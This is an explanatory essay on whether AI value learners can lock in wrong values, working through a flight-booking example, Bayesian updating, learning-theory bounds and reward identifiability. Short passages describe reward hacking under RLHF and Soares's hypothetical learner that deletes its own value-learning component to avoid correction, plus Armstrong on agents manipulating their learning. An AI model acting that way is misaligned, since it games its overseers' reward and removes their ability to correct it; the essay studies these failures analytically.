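# Can a value learner get stuck on the wrong values? Lock-in and non-convergence under finite, unrepresentative feedback

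## What is a value learner, and what would it mean for it to get stuck?

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person or group wants from the evidence they give it, and acts on what it infers. This evidence, called feedback, can take almost any form, including choices, ratings, demonstrations, corrections, and even a written goal. The idea arose because goals are hard to write by hand. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares the task with recognising cats in video. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats, but programmers can build a system that learns to do so from labelled examples, and perhaps a system could learn which outcomes people value in a similar way. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most ambitious version, a system that would understand what humans care about well enough to serve them better than they could serve themselves.

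More modest value learners are already widely used. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Any such system will be wrong at first, which is fine if it improves as it learns. The worry is that it might settle on a mistaken account of what people want and keep it no matter how much more they tell it. Stating that worry precisely takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and probability.

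### Booking a flight

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) contains an example small enough to work through by hand. Alice wants a software assistant to book her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight.

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or course of action a number for how good it is. Alice's true reward, which expresses what she wants, is minus the price, minus 5 for each stopover, and minus 3 if the flight is overnight. The assistant never sees this function directly, and Alice may be unable to write it out in full. The assistant instead uses a proxy reward, a reward function that someone wrote down or a system learned, in place of the true one.

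A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "book the flight with the highest reward". Rewards and policies are usually defined within a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a number of steps after which the process ends. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses one to model a robot that crosses a grid of grass and dirt to reach a target, where each step changes which squares the robot can reach next. Booking a flight is nearly the smallest Markov decision process possible, since it ends after one action and one reward.

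Alice builds her proxy by trial and error. She starts with −1 for every dollar of the fare. The assistant picks the cheapest flight, which has a stopover, so she adds −5 for every stop. Now it picks the flight she would have picked, so she stops adjusting the proxy. The penalties come from Mindermann and colleagues, but the fares below are invented.

| Flight | Fare | Stops | Overnight | Score without an overnight penalty | Score with the penalty |
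|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | $100 | 0 | no | −100 | −100 |
| B (training) | $97 | 1 | no | −102 | −102 |
| C (training) | $96 | 1 | yes | −101 | −104 |
| D (later) | $100 | 0 | no | −100 | −100 |
| E (later) | $98 | 0 | yes | −98 | −101 |

In training, flight A scores highest under both reward functions. Alice has no reason to notice that she left something out, because the only overnight flight on offer already scores lower than A because of its stop. Later, a cheap, direct, overnight flight, E, becomes available. The assistant books E if its reward function lacks the penalty and D if it includes it. Under Alice's true reward function, E is worth −101 and D, the best available flight, is worth −100, so her regret (the true reward lost compared with the best available behaviour) is 1.

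A dollar of regret is small, but the same pattern can occur whatever the stakes. Mindermann and colleagues also give a grocery example. Alice rewards her robot for buying food with vitamin A, and it buys carrots. When it visits a different shop, it buys an energy bar that contains vitamin A but also an unhealthy ingredient she never thought to penalise.

### What the assistant can conclude

An assistant that treats Alice's proxy as evidence of what she wants can consider several reward functions at once. Its hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it can consider, which here contains two, one with the overnight penalty and one without. Its prior is the probability it gives each one before seeing any feedback, and its posterior is the probability afterwards.

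Bayes' rule connects the two. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, gives the odds form: prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds. In symbols, for two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence e:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid e)}{P(H_2\mid e)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(e\mid H_1)}{P(e\mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds, 1:1, on whether Alice minds flying overnight. It then observes that she is content with a reward function that leads to flight A. If Alice makes no mistakes, she would be content with that choice in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:1. (An Alice who slipped now and then would leak a little information through her slips, since she would slip towards C less often if she disliked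 it more.)

Now suppose Alice chooses between D and E herself, and picks D. Suppose also that someone who dislikes overnight flights would pick D nine times in ten, and someone who does not mind them would pick it one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is 9, the posterior odds are 9:1, and the assistant should be 90% confident that the penalty belongs in her reward function.

This multiplication has two important consequences for getting stuck. Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't change their odds, however much of it there is. And a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays there, because zero times any finite likelihood ratio is still zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base a design principle on the first consequence. If two reward functions would produce similar behaviour in the training environment, the robot should treat them as equally likely, regardless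 of which one the designer wrote down. An assistant that takes Alice literally instead puts all its probability on "no penalty", even though she never considered the matter.

### Stuck, or not there yet

A learner is locked in when it holds a wrong reward function that its normal learning will not change. This excludes a learner that would correct itself after another week of ordinary use, but includes one that could be fixed only by outside intervention, such as engineers rebuilding it with a larger hypothesis space.

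Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" differently, to mean that the values of a society or its rulers stay fixed for a very long time. This can happen without any value learner, and an assistant can be locked in about one traveller's taste in flights without fixing the values of a society.

Non-convergence is a broader notion than lock-in and means failing to reach the true reward function with more data. A learner can fail by settling on a wrong reward function, as in lock-in, or by never settling at all. An assistant that stays at 1:1 odds on overnight flights forever fails to converge without locking in.

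A value learner may also never settle because its reward function keeps being revised. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes an engineer who test-drives a self-driving car, finds that the reward function leads to bad behaviour somewhere, revises it and tries again. The paper calls this a never-ending process for many systems, because the car keeps encountering road layouts and traffic situations that the engineer did not foresee. Endless revision is not obviously a failure. It is roughly what one would hope for if the corrections become rarer and smaller, but not if each one breaks something else.

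All these definitions assume that a true reward exists. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader objected that someone with different life experiences would end up with different values, so there may be no single complete function to learn. The essay's author replied that as long as one can rank all possible courses of action, some utility function makes the top-ranked course optimal, and one could call that function the true one. Another reader found this no clearer, since calling a course "best" already assumes a standard that nobody has specified. The objection seems serious for the values of a whole person, and more so for those of humanity. It has little force for Alice and her flights, and the failures below can happen even when the true reward is definite.

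### Five causes of failure

At least five things can prevent a value learner from learning the true reward. One useful way to distinguish them is by whether more of the same feedback would help.

If the assistant has only had too little data so far, more data would correct it. When Alice prefers A to B, the assistant can conclude only that avoiding a stopover is worth more than $3 to her. If she later pays $104 to fly direct when a flight with a stop costs $100, the value must be above $4, and if she refuses to pay $106, it must be below $6. Further choices at other fares would narrow the estimate toward $5. The assistant isn't stuck, but it can still do damage in the meantime. The essay on ambitious value learning lists acting on a utility function before it has converged among the problems to expect in practice.

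Her dislike of overnight flights is different, because the data are equally likely under each candidate. Even if Alice approves the choice of A from the same three flights a thousand times, the assistant's odds don't change, because each approval multiplies them by 1. Different feedback would help, such as whether she prefers B or C, the two rejected flights. Soares retells a parable from machine learning about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods. The pictures with tanks were taken on one day and those without on another, and the classifier had learned to distinguish a sunny day from a cloudy one. He fears the same mistake with values. A training set might include real people, both happy and suffering, but no mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, because nobody thought to include them. A system trained on it could then learn to value the dolls as highly as happy people.

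The first of eight research topics in Taylor et al. (2016) is how to train systems to detect cases that the training data leave highly under-determined and to notify people of them. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, a learner that keeps both can still ask which is right, but one that chooses by some rule of simplicity and keeps no record of the choice has settled, possibly on the wrong hypothesis.

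More data can do harm when the learner is misspecified, meaning that none of the hypotheses it considers describes how the feedback is really produced. Suppose that Alice's employer pays for her flights, but the assistant assumes that she pays for them herself. Each expensive booking then counts as evidence that she hardly cares about money, and a hundred such bookings make the assistant nearly certain of it. Mindermann and colleagues observed something like this in simulation. Their simulated designer's true reward was quadratic in the features of the options, but the learner assumed it was linear. The learner's posterior narrowed to a few candidates, while its regret in new environments stayed high.

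The learner can also misinterpret a judgement. People often rate a situation highly because of what it leads to. Alice, for example, might be glad to reach the airport early, but not because she likes airports. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a deliberately simple example, that a standard reward-learning method produces severely misaligned behaviour when it treats such ratings as judgements about ends, even if the ratings mix means with ends only slightly.

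In practice, it can be hard to tell misspecification from uninformative data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses reward hacking, in which a system finds outputs that score well on the reward model but serve people badly, often because they are repetitive or far too long. It treats this as a case of decision-making under misspecification. The reward model may fit the comparisons it learned from quite well, but training against it pushes the system towards outputs unlike any in those comparisons. New examples of such outputs would fix the reward model if it could represent the true reward and had only lacked data, but otherwise they would just shift its errors elsewhere.

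A learner can also get stuck because it stops gathering evidence or stops learning from it. More of the same feedback might correct the learner, but it no longer receives or uses any. *The Specification Trap* (2025) finds this problem built into ordinary RLHF, where developers train a reward model, freeze it and optimise the system against it. Until the next retraining, the system gets no new information about the values the reward model is meant to represent. Developers chose this setup and can change it.

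Training may also produce the habit without anyone choosing it. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports experiments with a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on tasks that call for gathering information. The model's reward rose during training, but it did not gather more information. When the experimenters held its actions fixed and had hand-written rules or a stronger model update the beliefs instead, informative actions became much more closely linked to reward. The small model had used what it found out so poorly that gathering information barely increased its reward. These tasks did not involve learning anyone's values, so the experiments show a mechanism that could operate in a value learner, but not that it does. Training that stalls in a local minimum, a setting that no small adjustment improves, has much the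 same effect because new feedback changes nothing.

Finally, something may change irreversibly. Buying a non-refundable ticket is a minor example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a more serious one. An engineer tests her robot on grass and dirt but never considers lava, so the robot's score for lava is arbitrary. When the robot encounters lava, it may drive in. Later feedback can teach the engineer something, but it comes too late to save the robot.

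The irreversible change can also happen inside the learner. Soares imagines a system that currently gives a high rating to a world full of those smiling mechanical dolls. It correctly predicts that more training data would lower the rating and lead it to make fewer dolls, and it is able to delete the part of itself that learns values. If it takes the action with the highest rating, it may well delete that part, and further feedback could then no longer change its values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, attributes the difficulty to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent already has some values while it is learning others, and these can affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to manipulate the process. He thinks the problem can be fully solved for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions, though he acknowledges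 that this design may be too restrictive.

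## How much can a learner establish from a finite sample of feedback?

Too little data seems like the least harmful of the five causes of failure because more data fixes it, though it's not obvious how much more a learner needs or how it could tell that it has enough. Learning theorists have given several answers, using different definitions of success and different assumptions about where the feedback comes from.

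### Settling on an answer without knowing it

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of language learning that he called identification in the limit. In this model, a language is a set of sentences. The learner receives sentences from the language one at a time, in an endless sequence that includes every sentence at least once, and after each one it guesses which language they come from. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point, and often it can't, because the next sentence might contradict a guess that fit all the earlier ones.

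The examples need not be sentences. Suppose Alice's assistant has to learn how long a layover she will tolerate, and it sees only bookings she accepts. The possible answers are "up to one hour", "up to two hours" and so on without end, plus "any length". Each limit allows every layover the previous one allows and some longer ones, and "any length" allows them all. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every member of a collection with this structure.

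*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) presents the proof as a method for making any learner fail. The learner sees accepted bookings with one-hour layovers until it settles on "up to one hour", then two-hour layovers as well until it settles on "up to two hours", and so on. If the learner keeps up, it changes its guess forever. The sequence then contains layovers of every length, so the right answer is "any length", and the learner never settles on that. If the learner stops keeping up, perhaps by jumping to "any length" during the seven-hour stage, it sees only layovers of seven hours or less from then on. The right answer is then "up to seven hours", and no accepted booking will ever contradict the learner's guess.

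So the cautious learner never settles, and the bold one locks in on a guess that is too permissive. Refusals would solve the problem, because the assistant could guess "any length" until Alice first refuses a layover, then always guess one hour less than the shortest layover she has refused. As long as every length eventually comes up, the assistant will settle on the right answer.

In correcting misreadings of the theorem, Johnson points out that it covers every possible learner, including those with sensible biases, such as switching to a smaller set if nothing outside it has appeared in 1,000 examples. He also explains that the difficulty comes from how the candidate languages overlap, not from how complicated each one is. Even infinitely many languages would be easy to learn if no two shared a sentence, because the first sentence would identify the right one.

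The asymmetry carries over to real assistants. Approved behaviour can show that a learner's guess is too narrow, but it can't directly contradict a guess that is too broad. This is a concern when an assistant learns from demonstrations or approvals alone. It is less of a concern with the comparisons used in RLHF, because people reject an option in each one.

The impossibility result carries over much less well. Gold required the learner to succeed on every possible sequence, however misleading, and to get the answer exactly right, but he set no deadline. Alice doesn't plan her trips to mislead her assistant, and she would accept an estimate of eleven hours when her limit is really twelve, but she wants that estimate within the year. Johnson makes a similar objection to applying the theorem to children learning to talk. He compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no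 accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but is not a practical concern for people who make calculators.

If the examples are drawn at random, the absence of long layovers is also evidence. Suppose the layovers on offer are spread evenly from 1 to 24 hours, and the ten that Alice accepts all last three hours or less. Each of those layovers had a 1 in 24 chance of turning up if she accepts any length, and a 1 in 3 chance if her limit is three hours. The likelihood ratio is 8 to the power of 10, or more than a billion to one in favour of the limit. But this depends on what was on offer. If her usual airport has no long layovers, the ten short ones are not evidence of whether she would accept a long one.

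### Guarantees for the typical case

A deadline makes Gold's kind of success almost impossible. Johnson's example needs only two languages that share some sentences. If the first *n* examples belong to both languages, no learner can be sure of naming the right one by example *n*. Shafer's (2021) lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit*, use the limitations of Gold's definition to motivate Leslie Valiant's probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which displaced it in the 1980s.

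Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning relaxes the standard of success but assumes that the examples are independent samples from a fixed distribution, which the learner need not know. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution, where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. The guarantee is only probabilistic because the learner may get an unlucky sample.

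The simplest guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the hypothesis space is finite and contains the truth, and the feedback contains no mistakes. A hypothesis that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases will agree with all *m* samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the space has |H| members, the probability that any such hypothesis survives is at most |H| times that. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

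$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose Alice's reward function may include or omit each of twenty possible penalties, which makes 2²⁰ hypotheses, or about a million. By the formula, 1,686 examples are enough to give 95% confidence that the learner will predict her choices with 99% accuracy. So few are enough because the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

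The guarantee is about the average case, though. A hypothesis that is right 99% of the time can be wrong about every case of a kind that makes up 0.1% of the total. The learner may not even have seen one. If a kind of situation has a frequency of 0.1%, the probability that 2,000 independent samples all miss it is

$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.135$$

or about 13.5%. So the assistant could have more data than the formula asks for, satisfy the PAC guarantee in full, and still have roughly a one in seven chance of knowing nothing about overnight flights, if they are that rare. Getting the chance below 1% takes 4,603 samples. With a hundred different kinds of situation, each at 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 would miss between 13 and 14 of them on average.

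*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) contains a similar calculation for demonstrations. If an expert can reach K different states, and each appears in any one demonstration with probability at least *p*, then N demonstrations miss at least one of them with probability at most K(1 − p)^N. For 100 states and a *p* of 0.1%, it takes about 7,600 demonstrations to lower this bound to 5%. The rarest state largely determines how many demonstrations are needed, and learning what the expert wants there takes more than seeing it once.

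The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner cannot avoid these problems by making no assumptions and relying only on the data. Suppose 4,000 situations are equally common, and Alice might approve or disapprove of them in any pattern. A sample of 2,000 reveals her verdict on at most half. For each unseen situation, she approves in exactly half of the patterns that fit what the learner has seen, so any method of guessing is wrong half the time when averaged over those patterns. Since at least half the situations are unseen, the average error across all situations is at least a quarter, and for any learner there is some pattern on which it does at least that badly.

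A learner can learn from a finite sample only if it assumes something that connects the cases it has seen to the cases it hasn't, such as that Alice's reward is a sum of a few penalties. This assumption restricts the learner's hypothesis space, which can also exclude her true reward.

### Low priors and zero priors

A Bayesian learner can give an implausible hypothesis a low prior, which is a gentler restriction than excluding it. If the data are informative, the low prior does little harm.

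Suppose the assistant starts with odds of a million to one against Alice minding overnight flights, but she does mind. She picks the daytime flight nine times in ten, while someone who didn't mind would pick it one time in ten. Each daytime choice therefore multiplies the odds that she minds by 9, and each overnight choice divides them by 9. In a typical run of ten choices, she picks the daytime flight nine times and the overnight flight once, which multiplies the odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million, and brings them to about 43 to one in favour. The assistant passes even odds after about eight choices, and starting from a trillion to one against would only raise that to about sixteen.

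Recovery takes much longer if each choice is weak evidence. If Alice picked the daytime flight 55% of the time, and someone who didn't mind picked it 45% of the time, recovering from the million-to-one prior would take about 690 choices on average. Rare choices also slow recovery. If only one booking in a thousand offers a choice of this kind, collecting even the eight highly informative choices takes about 8,000 bookings. If the prior is exactly zero, no number of choices is enough, and the posterior typically concentrates on whichever available hypotheses predict the data best, a result known as Berk's theorem.

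Statisticians call a posterior consistent if it concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. Joseph Doob proved the first general theorem on consistency in 1949. It assumes that the observations are drawn independently from one of the distributions under consideration and that different hypotheses predict different distributions of data. Under these assumptions and some mild technical conditions, the posterior is consistent for every possible truth outside a set with prior probability zero.

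If the hypothesis space is a finite list and every member has a positive prior, there are no exceptions, because only the empty set has probability zero. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) notes that when the unknown has infinitely many dimensions, the exceptions can make up a very large set, even if the prior looks sensible. The exceptions are also negligible only according to the learner's own prior. If an assistant gives zero probability to anyone minding overnight flights, Doob's theorem still holds, but Alice, who does mind them, is one of the exceptions.

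Lorraine Schwartz proved a theorem in 1965 that applies to one truth at a time. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes its two conditions. The first is that the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any positive Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. This divergence is the average amount that each observation adds to the log odds of the truth against a rival hypothesis. (In the example above, it is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, for the hypothesis that Alice doesn't mind.) The second condition is that statistical tests exist that distinguish the truth from hypotheses that are not close to it, with error rates that fall towards zero as the data grow.

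A prior can satisfy a weaker version of the first condition and still fail. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman considered someone who repeatedly measures a fixed quantity, with errors whose distribution is symmetric around zero but otherwise unknown. Their prior for the error distribution used a Dirichlet process, a standard way to put probabilities on whole distributions. This prior gives positive probability to distributions that approximate any symmetric distribution. Yet for some error distributions, the posterior for the quantity never converges to the right value and can keep swinging between two wrong ones. *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015) describes the example as a surprising discovery in the field.

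The trouble arises because a Dirichlet process generates only distributions that put all their probability on separate points, while measurements from a smooth distribution never repeat. The posterior therefore behaves much as if the errors followed the curve on which the prior was centred, here a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. If the real errors cluster well to either side of zero, the Cauchy curve fits best when centred near one cluster or the other, but the correct value lies between them. Schwartz's condition fails because the divergence from a smooth distribution to one made of separate points is infinite.

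A learner that tries to infer both what a person values and how their choices stray from those values faces a problem with a similar structure, so the example is a warning that a flexible prior on how choices stray can spoil the inference about values. It is too weak a basis for predicting that value learners will behave the same way, because an assistant with a short list of hypotheses can't run into the problem, and RLHF systems don't usually compute a posterior at all. The assumption that observations are independent is also weak here, since an assistant's bookings affect which choices Alice faces next. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which the counterpart of Doob's theorem fails when the observations are not independent draws from a single distribution.

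### Bounds for learning rewards from demonstrations

We can infer little from these general results about how much feedback a reward learner needs in practice. Theorists have mostly studied that question for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner observes an expert acting in a Markov decision process and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough for some algorithm, and a lower bound is a number that every algorithm needs on the hardest problems.

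*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) derived the first lower bound on the number of samples needed. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) analysed how to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proved upper and lower bounds for a stricter version of that task. The most recent result is in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026).

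In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

| Bound | What it counts | What the learner recovers | Main assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio | Trajectories | One reward function from a finite set | Two actions; reward depends only on the state; the best action wins by a fixed margin | At least of order S log S |
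| Metelli and colleagues (2021) | Queries to a simulator and the expert | The feasible set, judged against chosen reference rewards | The learner can query any state | About γ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) is enough |
| Metelli and colleagues (2023) | Queries to a simulator and the expert | The whole feasible set, to within ε in the worst case | The learner can query any state; fixed number of steps | Of order H³SA(log(1/δ) + S) / ε², from above and below |
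| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Expert trajectories, *n* | The weights in a reward function | Known environment; reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features; the weights are identifiable | Squared error of order *d*/*n* in the simplest case |

The 2023 upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, but can be far apart for a given problem. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 on rewards between −1 and 1, and a 1% chance of failure, the lower bound is about 7 million samples. The upper bound, for an algorithm that samples everything equally, is about 3 trillion, which is several hundred thousand times larger.

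These 7 million samples show where each action leads and are not human judgements, because Metelli and colleagues state their main theorems for a learner that already knows what the expert would do in every state. The learner needs the samples because it can't tell what an expert is aiming for without knowing what the expert's actions bring about. It ends up with the feasible set, which contains the true reward. Picking out the true reward from that set is a problem of identifiability, which more samples of the same kind don't solve.

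The same paper also shows that a narrower hypothesis space can make the learner's answer less stable. Suppose the expert can choose between two actions. The first leads to state X with probability slightly above one half and to state Y otherwise, and the second leads to each with equal probability. If rewards depend only on the state and the expert chooses the first action, the expert must like X at least as much as Y. But if the learner's estimate of the first action's probability of reaching X is slightly below one half, it concludes the reverse, so an arbitrarily small error about the environment can produce a large error about values. If rewards aren't restricted to depend only on the state, small errors about the environment lead only to small errors about values.

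Other recent work estimates a single reward function instead of a set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves finite-sample guarantees for one "canonical" reward, which a least-squares rule selects from all those that fit the expert's policy. The learner converges to this reward, which may not be the expert's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the recovered reward. Part of this bound is the error in estimating the expert's policy multiplied by coefficients that depend on coverage, so poor coverage weakens the guarantee even when the policy estimate is equally good.

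Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound on how poorly the learned policy fits the expert's behaviour that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so dividing the bound by ten now takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. They also show that no method can estimate the weights fundamentally better when the environment is deterministic and the expert fits the model, which assumes someone who usually chooses well but with some randomness. At one unit of randomness and with ten features, a thousand demonstrations give an expected squared error of about 0.01.

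But this error weights each feature by how much it shapes the demonstrated behaviour, so the learner can be badly wrong about a rarely relevant feature without adding much to the total. In the simplest case, where the features vary independently, a feature that appears in one trajectory in a thousand takes about 250 times as many demonstrations to learn to the same accuracy as one that appears in half of them. The rare situations that a PAC guarantee can ignore also take many demonstrations to learn about here.

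Similar arithmetic applies to comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons amounts to logistic regression if the model is a weighted sum of features, and it lists 4,096 features for a LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters. Errors in logistic regression also shrink roughly as *d*/*n*, the number of features divided by the number of comparisons, so it would take about 41,000 comparisons to bring that ratio down to 0.1. This is only a rough guide because developers usually train the whole network, not just the final weights.

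Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's upper bound also holds when no reward function in the hypothesis space explains the expert. As the number of demonstrations *n* grows, the learner's distance from the best-fitting reward function in the space shrinks at the rate of 1/*n*, but the mismatch between that function and the expert's behaviour remains.

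## Could unlimited feedback of one kind reveal what a person values?

Suppose Alice's assistant could watch her book flights forever and learn exactly how she behaves in every situation she faces. It might still not know what she wants. It could learn this only if her true reward is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would single it out.

Unlimited feedback of one kind usually wouldn't reveal what a person values. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the feasible set, the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. It always includes the constant function, which gives every action the same reward. If Alice cares about nothing, every possible booking is optimal, including the ones she makes. The set also includes her true reward with every number doubled, which is harmless because an assistant that maximised it would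 make the same choices as one that maximised her true reward.

### Moving reward from one step to another

Potential shaping changes a reward function more subtly. Ng and two colleagues described it in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with zero for states where the process ends. Then replace the reward R with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

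where *s* is the present state, *a* the action, *s'* the next state and γ the discount factor. Each step into a state earns that state's discounted potential, and the next step out of it pays the potential back.

An example with three states and invented numbers shows the effect. Alice can fly from home to her destination directly or through a hub. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 at home, −50 at the hub and 0 at the destination.

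| Flight | R | R' |
|---|---|---|
| Home to destination | −100 | −100 + 0 − 10 = −110 |
| Home to hub | −49 | −49 − 45 − 10 = −104 |
| Hub to destination | −60 | −60 + 0 + 50 = −10 |

Under R, the direct flight is worth −100 and the route through the hub is worth −49 + 0.9 × (−60) = −103. Under R', the direct flight is worth −110 and the hub route is worth −104 + 0.9 × (−10) = −113. The direct flight is better by 3 in both cases. The difference stays the same for any potential, because the added terms cancel along each route except for the starting state's potential, which is the same for every route from home.

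Yet under R, Alice dislikes the two legs about equally, while under R' she hates flying to the hub and hardly minds flying on from it. No number of bookings like these would show which is right.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to decide whether this matters. It treats a source of data as a function *f* that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data the source would produce. Two reward functions belong to the same group if *f* returns the same data for both. Unlimited data can lead a learner to the right group, but can't distinguish between the group's members.

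Let *g* be whatever the learner computes from its reward function, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

An assistant that settles on R' is locked in. But as long as Alice's options stay the same, it books exactly what an assistant with the true reward would book, so her regret is zero.

Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for several kinds of data. One kind is the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's long-run value). Better actions are therefore more likely, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Other kinds are comparisons between trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, or between fragments of trajectories.

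| Unlimited data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour that includes every best action | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions best |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
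| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The rewards of impossible steps, the overall scale and, in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

The condition on optimal behaviour rules out the constant function, because someone who cared about nothing and showed every optimal action would sometimes take each available action. In a fixed environment, all of these sources except noiseless comparisons are enough to compute an optimal policy. So the ambiguity Ng and Russell described need not do harm by itself.

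It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. The standard model of noise makes mistakes more common when the options are close in value. If G(A) and G(B) are the total discounted rewards of two options, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{\beta G(A)}}{e^{\beta G(A)}+e^{\beta G(B)}}$$

Suppose β is 0.2 and Alice compares flights with equal fares. A stopover lowers a flight's value to her by 5, so she chooses a direct flight over one with a stop 73% of the time. Flying overnight lowers the value by 3, so she chooses a daytime flight over an overnight one 65% of the time. The natural logarithms of the odds are 1 and 0.6, and dividing them by β recovers the 5 and the 3. If Alice never made mistakes, she would choose the direct flight and the daytime flight every time, and her answers would show only which option she prefers, not how strongly.

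Noiseless answers can still show how strong a preference is when the choices involve a trade-off. For example, different fares narrowed the value of avoiding a stopover to between $4 and $6. What noiseless answers leave undetermined therefore depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment in which taking one action twice is exactly as good as taking another once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards.

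When outcomes are uncertain, knowing only how a person ranks them is not enough to choose between actions. Suppose Alice ranks a direct flight above a flight with a stop, and both above a cancellation. Her assistant can book a flight with a stop that is sure to run, worth −5, or a direct flight that the airline cancels half the time. If a direct flight is worth 0 and a cancellation is worth −8, the gamble is worth −4 and is the better choice. If a cancellation is instead worth −20, Alice's ranking is the same, but the gamble is worth −10 and is the worse choice.

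The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on people making mistakes exactly as the formula describes. The learner also needs to know β to recover the scale, since doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities.

If people in RLHF only compare answers to the same prompt, any amount added to the reward of every answer to that prompt cancels out. The reward model therefore can't learn from these comparisons whether one prompt leads to better outcomes than another. This is harmless for a chatbot that doesn't affect which prompts it receives, but might not be for one that can steer a conversation.

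### When the odds change

Ambiguity that is harmless in training can become serious when the same actions start to have different consequences. Suppose a flight arrives as planned 90% of the time and diverts to another airport 10% of the time, and Alice's bookings show that the flight is worth −5 to her on average. A normal arrival could be worth 0 to her and a diversion −50, or a normal arrival could be worth −10 and a diversion +40. Both possibilities average −5, so they predict the same bookings.

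In winter the flight diverts half the time. It is then worth −25 under the first explanation and +15 under the second. An assistant that had settled on the second would start seeking flights likely to divert.

Theorem 4.2 in Skalse and colleagues' paper shows that the error can be arbitrarily large. Whatever value we choose for each action whose odds have changed, some reward function gives the actions those values in the new environment and still fits the training behaviour perfectly. For Alice's flight, we can find such a function by solving two equations, one for the summer average and one for the winter average, with the rewards of the two outcomes as the unknowns. A reward of −256.25 for a normal arrival and 2,256.25 for a diversion makes the flight worth 1,000 in winter and keeps the summer average at −5.

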